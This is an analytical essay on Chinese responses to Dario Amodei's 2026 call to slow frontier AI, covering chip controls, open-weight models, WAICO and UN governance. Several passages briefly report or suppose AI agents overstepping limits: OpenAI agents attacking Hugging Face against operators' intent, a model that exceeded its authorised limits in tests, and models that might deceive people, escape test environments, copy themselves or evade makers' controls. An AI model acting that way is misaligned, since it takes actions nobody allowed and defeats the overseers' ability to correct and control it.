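Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI was now helping to build its own successors and that progress had sped up drastically since the summer. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

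His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

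Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that the essay sets out four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei considered an agreement on a global pause unlikely.

The essay also proposes measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wanted the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He wanted action against unauthorised distillation too, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. He had written in July that distillation let China build better models than its chip supply would normally allow.

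Within the plan, these measures are meant to preserve the American lead while American companies slow down. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's view that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States leads by eight months and its companies halve their pace for a year. They make six months' worth of progress while Chinese companies make twelve, so the lead falls to two months. If chip controls also halve China's pace, the lead stays at eight months. If the controls cut China's pace to a quarter, the lead grows to eleven.

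Chip controls would let Washington slow China down without its agreement. An American could regard this as a precaution in case Beijing refused to cooperate, but a Chinese official would see foreigners imposing a slowdown on Chinese companies while American companies decided for themselves how much to slow down.

People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as hoping to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Holding the lead steady would have been enough to protect American companies that slowed down. He could argue that a longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety, but Beijing would have to trust them to use it that way instead of pursuing better weapons or a larger share of the market.

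This passage from the essay is the best single piece of evidence for the containment reading, because Amodei openly lays out a plan to slow China.

### The replies from Beijing

The official replies were milder than the newspapers'. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. He did not reject talks or say that the risks were invented.

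Accounts conflict over what the commerce ministry was replying to. Stan writes that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. According to The Korea Times, the ministry was responding to an advisory in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called those claims groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

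The second account is more likely. A charge against "the US" makes more sense as a reply to three government agencies than to one executive's essay, and the commerce ministry had an obvious reason to answer the advisory. If so, the ministry did make the containment argument, but about American trade and technology policy, not about Amodei's call to slow down.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, came closer to linking the two subjects. In an essay posted on 13 September about the threat from powerful American models, he also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He may not have been answering Amodei, whose essay had appeared only the day before.

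The state newspaper *Global Times* went much further in an editorial on 13 September, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global governance. The charge of exclusion is only partly fair. Amodei left China out of the second step, where democracies would agree on standards, but included it in the third, after others might already have settled much of the content.

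The editorial acknowledged the danger of AI and argued that shutting China out of global innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". It shared the view of Chinese supporters of dialogue that neither country can make AI safe alone.

*China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, called the essay and the endorsements from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk "a coordinated play". The newspaper said the Americans wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared their proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the *China Daily* article at length.

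Even so, *China Daily*, a state newspaper, supported the AI safety dialogue that the two governments were planning. It wanted them to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and complained that treating AI as a zero-sum race made this harder. The same article accused American companies of containment, but that accusation was not a rejection of talks with the American government.

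The harshest language came from commentators who spoke only for themselves. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecommunications and technology policy, told the *Global Times* that Amodei's argument was "hostile" and "groundless". His main point was that Amodei admitted a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, yet proposed restricting China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead.

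Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, offered a commercial explanation. He said that if people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they will treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which increases its political importance and valuation and raises the barriers to new competitors. Liu nevertheless warned that the long-term risks deserved serious attention. Xiao Qian, a leading supporter of dialogue, also told the paper that Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage.

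Commercial interest and national containment are different motives, but the replies often treat them as one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and faced cheaper Chinese competitors whose models anyone could download. It would have had reason to want fewer competitors even if Washington had no strategy towards China. A policy that serves a company may also serve its government, but that alone doesn't show that the company acts for the government.

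Most of these replies appeared in English, for foreign readers, so they are weak evidence of opinion in China. But a separate *Global Times* commentary circulated on WeChat, the country's main messaging platform, under a headline about America's "tech right" targeting Chinese AI. Chinese scholars, including Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, had also made the broader argument in Chinese well before September.

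Critics other than Chinese nationalists share this reading. In June 2026 the German technology site The Decoder published *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, about an earlier essay in which Amodei imagined democracies using export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. The *Global Times* used the phrase "Cold War playbook" three months later. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and noted that he had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

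### Whether Washington has a single plan

The argument that American safety talk serves containment has two versions. In the stronger version, American companies and officials are coordinating a campaign in which safety is a pretext. In the weaker version, they disagree about much else but share the aim of keeping China behind.

Donald Trump's reaction is hard to reconcile with the claim that American calls for AI restraint are a coordinated campaign to hold China back. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He said that America was leading and that "whoever wins AI wins". A government running such a campaign would hardly have denounced the best-known call for restraint ten days before Trump was due to meet Xi.

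Trump had not adopted Amodei's China measures in full. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China less advanced ones, such as Nvidia's H200. His administration had not imposed the harsher available penalties for chip smuggling in Southeast Asia, or sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation. It worried that Beijing would respond by restricting rare earths, metals needed to make missiles and drones. The British website UnHerd even published an article accusing Amodei of helping China, Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

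For the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) interviewed several commentators who thought the quarrel between American officials and AI companies concealed an agreement. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that the officials wanted to preserve American technological hegemony, while the companies talked of slowing down to stop competitors from narrowing the gap. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade saw a consensus that AI would decide whether American global hegemony could continue. He called the companies' warnings about runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for huge investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

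Much of this is right. NDTV also concludes that Trump and Amodei agree on the need to prevent China from catching up, and Amodei's words about widening the lead clearly support that conclusion. But Ma and Li take the argument too far. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, then nothing an American says about the pace of AI can count against the theory. The shared aim also doesn't show that the warnings are false, since someone can want to beat a rival and still fear the technology they are both building.

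Ma made one testable claim: "No company will actually slow down." Two companies already had, at least briefly. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

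These decisions delayed the companies while Chinese competitors kept working, which does not fit a pure strategy of containment. Ma could reply that the pauses were short, that they followed embarrassing accidents, and that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September anyway. That would be a fair answer to anyone who thought the companies had given up the race. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), by an American blogger who wants much more caution, makes a related complaint that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. But the pauses do show that fear of an accident sometimes changes what American companies do, even when the change puts them at a disadvantage.

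The weaker version of the containment reading therefore still holds, and it may be enough for a Chinese negotiator. Washington's motives still matter in one respect. If Washington restricts chips to buy time for safety, it might relax some restrictions in return for a slowdown it could verify. If it restricts them to stay ahead, China could offer the same slowdown and get nothing. Amodei's sequel in November points towards the second motive, because he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". However, he does not speak for the government, and he also welcomed the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

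Amodei's approach has a drawback even for someone who shares all his fears. A column in The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a race between two countries, by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it, which is roughly the danger Amodei's chip controls are meant to prevent. According to the column, the follower in the model stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, not when its supply of chips falls. By the column's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

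If the model is right, Americans who want China to slow down need Chinese officials to believe their warnings. Those officials have less reason to believe a warning from someone who also says how much further ahead he wants his own country to be.

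## The view that frontier AI risk is an American preoccupation

Some Chinese participants in the debate accept that American warnings about superintelligence are sincere, but think they focus on the wrong problems. These participants worry more about banned content, fraud, jobs and data, and about whether AI will make factories and hospitals work better.

Chinese regulators had similar priorities before the current talks. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) cites a white paper from the industry ministry's think tank that put control of online information and network security first, as one would expect in a paper on AI-generated content. The article also cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI and related technologies could displace about 26 per cent of China's existing jobs over two decades.

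### Di Dongsheng's two paths

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials, set out a broader version of this view in *China's AI Strategy* in September 2025. He compares American AI companies to Daoists seeking immortality. In his account, they expect a general-purpose model to reach sudden enlightenment, or the "singularity", after which it would match the best experts in every field and speed up its own development. Americans fear that China will reach this point first, and hope to win the whole competition by reaching it themselves. Di suspects that AI may keep approaching it without ever arriving.

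He says China follows a path called "AI plus", in which companies apply AI to particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals and earn money from customers. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman. His examples include a robotics company that automates laboratory experiments for drug and chip makers, and its café, where two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day.

Di also wants Chinese companies to give their models away abroad, to gain data and revenue from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States. He would use subsidies and diplomatic pressure, and accept losses if necessary. He likens the approach to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists gained strength in rural areas before attacking the cities.

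His essay is about competition, but if he is right about the singularity, officials who negotiate over superintelligence are wasting their time. It doesn't follow that negotiating over loss of control in general is also a waste of time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from godlike, but they still did something their operators had not intended.

Di expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, because robots will even build and repair the robots. When cars replaced carriages, he writes, coachmen gave way to a larger number of drivers. He expects China's engineers and scientists to suffer more than its humanities graduates. In his view, work would become a privilege, and humanity would divide into people who control AI and people controlled by it. He also predicts "distribution according to disruption", in which the groups that most alarm their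 rulers receive the most benefits. Marx's followers had expected abundance to bring distribution according to need.

These fears are hard to reconcile with Di's doubts about the singularity. Machines that could replace workers in most professions and maintain themselves would already have many of the abilities that worry American safety researchers. Rebecca Arcesati, who introduces the English translation, notes that Di predicts America's AI bubble will burst but seems less concerned that China may have one too.

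### Two agendas in one meeting

The same difference appears in the Track II meetings that Geopolitechs describes. The Chinese participants mostly raised chip restrictions and everyday regulation, including rules for chatbots that imitate people. The Americans asked whether models might come to understand their own situation and learn to deceive people. They also worried that a model with tools, memory and access to open networks might exceed its permissions and obtain resources on its own.

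The Americans said they were not ignoring jobs, privacy or copyright, but that frontier models create risks that existing laws were not designed to handle. They wanted warning systems in place before a catastrophe, because rules made afterwards might come too late. They added that an accident in the United States would quickly reach China, so China would not be making a concession by helping to prevent one.

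The two sides disagreed about what deserved attention first, but both could be right about the facts, since one was mostly describing present problems and the other a possible future. An urgent subject isn't necessarily a good one for negotiation. Beijing can decide how to register chatbots, for example, without Washington's agreement. Resolving the dispute over chip restrictions does require both governments, but those restrictions are a grievance about American policy rather than a risk created by AI.

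Fraud is one Chinese priority that does cross borders. Xiao proposes that the two countries cooperate against it, including by marking AI-generated material in compatible ways so that people in either country can recognise a deepfake. This would give the Chinese side a practical result while the harder discussion continued.

The Geopolitechs account is one participant's generalisation, and not every meeting divides this way. The Munich talks in February 2026, for example, covered the meaning of "loss of control".

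### Open models as a public good

The disagreement is more concrete over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese leaders usually call these models "open source", but James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, told Scientific American that an open-source model should also come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify it.

Chinese models of this kind have spread widely. Roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now use a Chinese base model, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it was released in March 2026, turned out to use DeepSeek V3.

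*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Zhang Huibin, a law professor, and Xu Lei call high-performing open models a "digital public good", partly because they make users more independent. A bank that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose the service overnight. A closed model from its own country solves the first two problems, but the supplier can still cut the bank off. If the bank holds the weights, it can run the model offline for as long as it likes.

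Releasing models openly also benefits China. Zhang expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. Openness helps Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power, because developers elsewhere improve their models. But the companies are less united than Di suggests in claiming that they "uniformly" choose openness. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its best. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at Moonshot, which makes the open model Kimi K3, said that researchers favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models.

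If open models are a public good, foreign safety limits on them can look like protection for companies that sell closed models. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said businesses should prefer Western models for cybersecurity. A Chinese expert replied in Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) that a developer's location doesn't determine whether its model is safe, and that Friar's remarks reflected pressure from cheaper Chinese competitors. The commerce ministry had already accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism" after Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies.

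The charge of protectionism is fair against a rule based on nationality, but much weaker against one based on what a model can do. By July, some people in Washington were discussing banning open models based on their country of origin. Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, says it has never sought a ban on open weights and calls them a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Several Chinese scholars would also base restrictions on capability.

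### The Chinese case for limits

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, and neither the developer nor a regulator can see who has modified the copies. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this problem at a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, and also described open weights as infrastructure with "implications for sovereignty".

Huang Li, whose research has state funding, proposes a negative list that would bar developers from publishing a model's weights if the model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or if the published weights could be used to find flaws in computer systems. At the court's roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open models with the government, submit frontier ones to security assessments and export controls, and generally keep the most sensitive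 ones closed.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that there was less reason to worry because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has that power, already owns better models. The computing requirement is some protection against a lone amateur, but a criminal group might rent the hardware. The argument also weakens the claim about public goods, because a model too expensive for a hacker to run may also be too expensive for a hospital in a poor country.

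In August 2026 Z.ai itself took the risk seriously enough to delay a release. It said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also limited the most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners.

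The company published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. An 11-day delay may give defenders time to repair some flaws, but it does little to prevent misuse a month later, when anyone who has downloaded the model can try to remove its safeguards.

The government followed on 16 October with draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI that is highly successful at attacking computer systems, escaping test environments and copying itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Frontier models would need a licence if they met any one of three tests:

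- At least two trillion parameters, or weights
- At least 10²⁶ calculations in training
- A place in the top ten of a leaderboard

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the first threshold. But the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and would simplify procedures for other open-source exports, including through automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control.

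Safety is probably not the only motive for the draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the list it would extend as technologies that give China leverage over other countries. Still, Chinese officials were now citing misuse and human control as reasons to restrict powerful models, which makes those concerns harder to dismiss as an American obsession. The public could comment until 15 November, and five days later the scope of the controls was still unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

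### What Chinese researchers measured

Some prominent Chinese scientists were already concerned about frontier AI risk when Di's essay appeared. Two months earlier, Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI. Company founders became more open about the subject in 2026. Xiao writes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and have emphasised safety evaluation. Liang's interest is less surprising than Tang's, because Di had named DeepSeek as an example of a Chinese company following the American path.

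Chinese organisations were also measuring the risks themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of the "unprecedented risks" of fast-improving models.

Concordia AI runs a separate platform that scores models from several countries. In its first results, published as *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk score recorded so far had risen over the previous year in all four areas:

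| Area | Rise in highest score |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low in every area, so a high score does not simply mean that a model is capable. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax had early spikes before their cyberattack scores fell. On these figures, Chinese models were at least as much of a problem as American ones.

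In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a new version of its testing platform in July, and in August it announced that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests might explain part of the rise. The scores also measure behavior in tests, not how often a model will cause an accident.

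### What still supports the view

Content rules and job losses already affect Chinese companies and workers, while an AI catastrophe remains a forecast. Companies are also required to follow the content rules, but much of the testing for severe risks is voluntary.

By the founders' own estimates, the most powerful models are also still American. Liang told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind. Tang had said in January that the gap might not have narrowed. If they are right, an American company will probably be the first to build a system that people cannot control, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask that company to solve the problem. In the Track II meetings, the Americans answered that such a system would harm China too.

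Beijing's tolerance of open models is further evidence that officials do not yet consider the danger acute. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government could have stopped DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their weights and evidently found the risk acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models will change this, because China already monitors its internet closely, but he thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks could.

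Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China believes Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open models. She expects Beijing would then close itself off rather than share what had happened, judging by its response to COVID-19.

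## The preference for the United Nations and the Global South

Many Chinese officials and scholars who want international rules for AI would rather negotiate them in a large forum, usually the United Nations, than with the United States alone. Since July 2026, they have also been able to point to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China initiated and will host in Shanghai. Their case depends heavily on the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

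### Why a large forum suits China

When two countries negotiate, either can block an agreement. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, so the United States needs allies as much as China does. Asian and African states have dominated debate there for decades, according to Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, and they are the countries WAICO's promoters most want to attract. The United States also can't exclude China from the UN, as it did from the meeting of national AI safety institutes it held in San Francisco in 2024.

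American hostility to global rules makes the UN even more useful to China. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, White House science official Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for a global consensus at the same meeting, and the next day he backed two new UN bodies on AI, Concordia AI reported. Ma could present China as a supporter of the UN without having to persuade Washington of anything.

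Poorer countries want access to the technology as well as a say in the rules. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* complained in November 2026 that they were badly under-represented in AI governance. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at a WAICO meeting in Beijing called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models. China can offer some of this. Besides promising 5,000 training places in July, Xi proposed working with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. Chinese companies also give away capable models. A health ministry in Zambia would probably find a free model, and staff trained to run it, more useful than taking part in a debate about superintelligence.

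China gains influence in return. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, leaves open in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* whether WAICO's members will shape its rules or adopt China's. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation could shape how AI is used without formal authority.

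A deal between Beijing and Washington could damage China's relationship with the Global South. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts think a rapid move towards a two-power framework, or "G2", would weaken China's emphasis on the UN and complicate its role as a voice for developing countries. China complains that a few rich countries write rules for everyone else. Countries such as Brazil could make the same complaint about China if it settled AI standards with the United States before presenting them to others.

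The objection to two-power rule-making is practical as well as a matter of China's image. If an American or Chinese AI agent shut down a hospital in Nairobi, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would give the Kenyan government no warning. Governments faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl disaster and set up an international system for reporting nuclear accidents.

Still, the objection is much stronger against some agreements than others. Kenya has a good claim to help set technical standards that Kenyan hospitals will have to follow. It has little reason to object if China and the United States each promise to stop their own companies from training a dangerous model, since that would restrain the two powers and protect everyone else. Waiting for 193 governments to approve such a promise could only delay it.

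### From a statement of principles to an organisation

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. SESEC singles out two of the initiative's principles as the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the treatment of AI as a global public good that countries should develop under the UN framework to narrow the gap between rich and poor. The initiative is a non-binding statement of principles.

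In July 2024 China took the second principle to the UN General Assembly with a resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and technology to use AI. China and the United States were not yet on opposite sides at the UN, and People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* says they co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions. These resolutions are recommendations, so co-sponsoring them committed neither government to much.

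China followed the resolution with meetings and courses. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends on capacity-building. Representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations attended the group's second meeting in New York on 6 May 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. China and Zambia had surveyed UN members beforehand about what they wanted from the group. The following week, 37 people from 35 developing countries came to Tsinghua for a workshop. Few details were available about what the group would do next.

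UN members agreed in 2024 to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly adopted terms for both in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. A draft from the previous month, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both to non-military AI. The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras doesn't expect these UN initiatives to produce binding rules and sees no discussion of a treaty.

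China has more influence over an organisation of its own. Li Qiang proposed one, WAICO, on 26 July 2025 at the Shanghai conference that also issued an action plan on AI governance. Ma told the UN that September that WAICO could complement the UN's own bodies. According to CGTN (2026), Chinese officials said in June 2026 that they were speeding up its creation, and described it as a response to the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide.

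Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Chinese state television reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July.

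Of those first 37 signatories, SESEC places 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Its list does not include India, Nigeria, or any member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. By November, Chinese officials counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. WAICO is therefore a large group of developing countries, but with some big ones missing, it can't claim to represent the Global South as a whole.

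WAICO may not legally exist yet, because its agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and China says it was the first to ratify. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had also accepted the agreement. It is unclear whether a third country has ratified. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. Tehran Times calls the Beijing meeting WAICO's "first summit", which would suggest that the organisation is already working. But the newspaper is unreliable on dates (it says Iran signed on 16 July and also in August), and members could have met before the agreement took effect.

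A Council of all members will make WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present. The Council tries to reach consensus but, if it fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The table applies these rules to three possible membership sizes, assuming everyone present votes.

| Countries that have ratified | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed if consensus fails |
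|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Until more countries ratify, China and one partner could run the organisation between them. Magliveras is right to worry about so few members having control, but wrong that a single vote could carry a decision when there are three members. Two-thirds of two rounds up to two, so a decision would need two votes. Once more countries have ratified, China could in principle be outvoted, because Magliveras describes no veto for any member. How often that happens will depend partly on who funds the organisation. Members contribute on a sliding scale, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals.

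### What these forums do about severe risk

Chinese officials present WAICO mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI. When Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry welcomed China's ratification on 9 November, he spoke of practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and Yicai's account of his remarks does not mention dangers. The agreement makes tackling AI risks one of WAICO's four purposes, but the functions Magliveras lists include matching suppliers of AI with buyers, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. He mentions no power to inspect a laboratory, demand an incident report or stop a training run.

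A group of experts has made a proposal much closer to what safety researchers want. In November 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led a report for a committee of the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance. About 40 people from Chinese and foreign institutions contributed. They warned of risks to "even human survival", according to *AI Safety in China #24*, and noted that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of frontier models.

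The experts wanted the UN at the centre of a broader system. Governments would agree on which risks could become uncontrollable and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would share testing tools so that one country could warn the rest about what it discovered. They would also prepare emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting a model's deployment.

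Suppose a shared test showed that an American model could copy itself and evade its maker's controls. A UN body could warn every government, and a hundred of them might stop using the model, which would be an advantage over a private call from Washington to Beijing. But only the American government, not the UN, could order the company to shut the model down. The Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The emergency procedures would therefore work only if both countries had already agreed to obey them.

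The report also had limited political backing. The Cyberspace Administration of China organises the conference, so its officials may well have read the proposals. But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter that experts, rather than political leaders, were still driving the discussion of frontier risk at the conference.

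Older treaty bodies may be a more practical place to start, because they already deal with particular weapons. China recently held a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A government white paper on arms control then described the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". Its sections on biological and nuclear weapons did not discuss AI.

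Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, wants UN-centred mechanisms to address biological risks too. She warns that people could remove a model's safeguards and use it to reconstruct dangerous organisms, and notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding verification system. This is one UN subject that Washington might be receptive to. Concordia AI points out that in 2025 Trump and a senior State Department official both spoke in favour of using AI to verify compliance with the convention.

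Military AI is harder to fit into the new forums because WAICO covers only civilian uses, and the draft terms for the UN panel and dialogue had the same limit. According to Tehran Times, an Iranian delegate nevertheless used the Beijing meeting to condemn American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran. The General Assembly passes separate resolutions on military AI, but the Lima principle on nuclear weapons came from a bilateral meeting.

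### Whether the preference is a way to avoid commitments

An American sceptic could suspect that China promotes large forums because they require little of it. The UN's AI bodies and WAICO have imposed no limits on Chinese developers. China can also support ambitious global rules without risk as long as the United States refuses to discuss them. In November 2026 Ambassador Xie Feng invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. He is unlikely to have expected it to accept, because Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI a year earlier and Washington was promoting its own group, Pax Silica, to secure AI and chip supply chains against China.

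The dates fit this suspicion less well. China published its initiative in 2023, before its first official talks on AI with the United States, and pursued the UN track whether relations with Washington were good or bad. It also had its own reasons to do so, including votes, customers and its standing among poorer countries. China has also been willing to meet Western governments individually. In May 2025, while talks with the United States were stalled, it held its first official AI dialogue with Britain and sent officials from five ministries and agencies. China's summary of that meeting included support for capacity-building in developing countries, so Beijing evidently sees no conflict between a bilateral meeting and a UN agenda.

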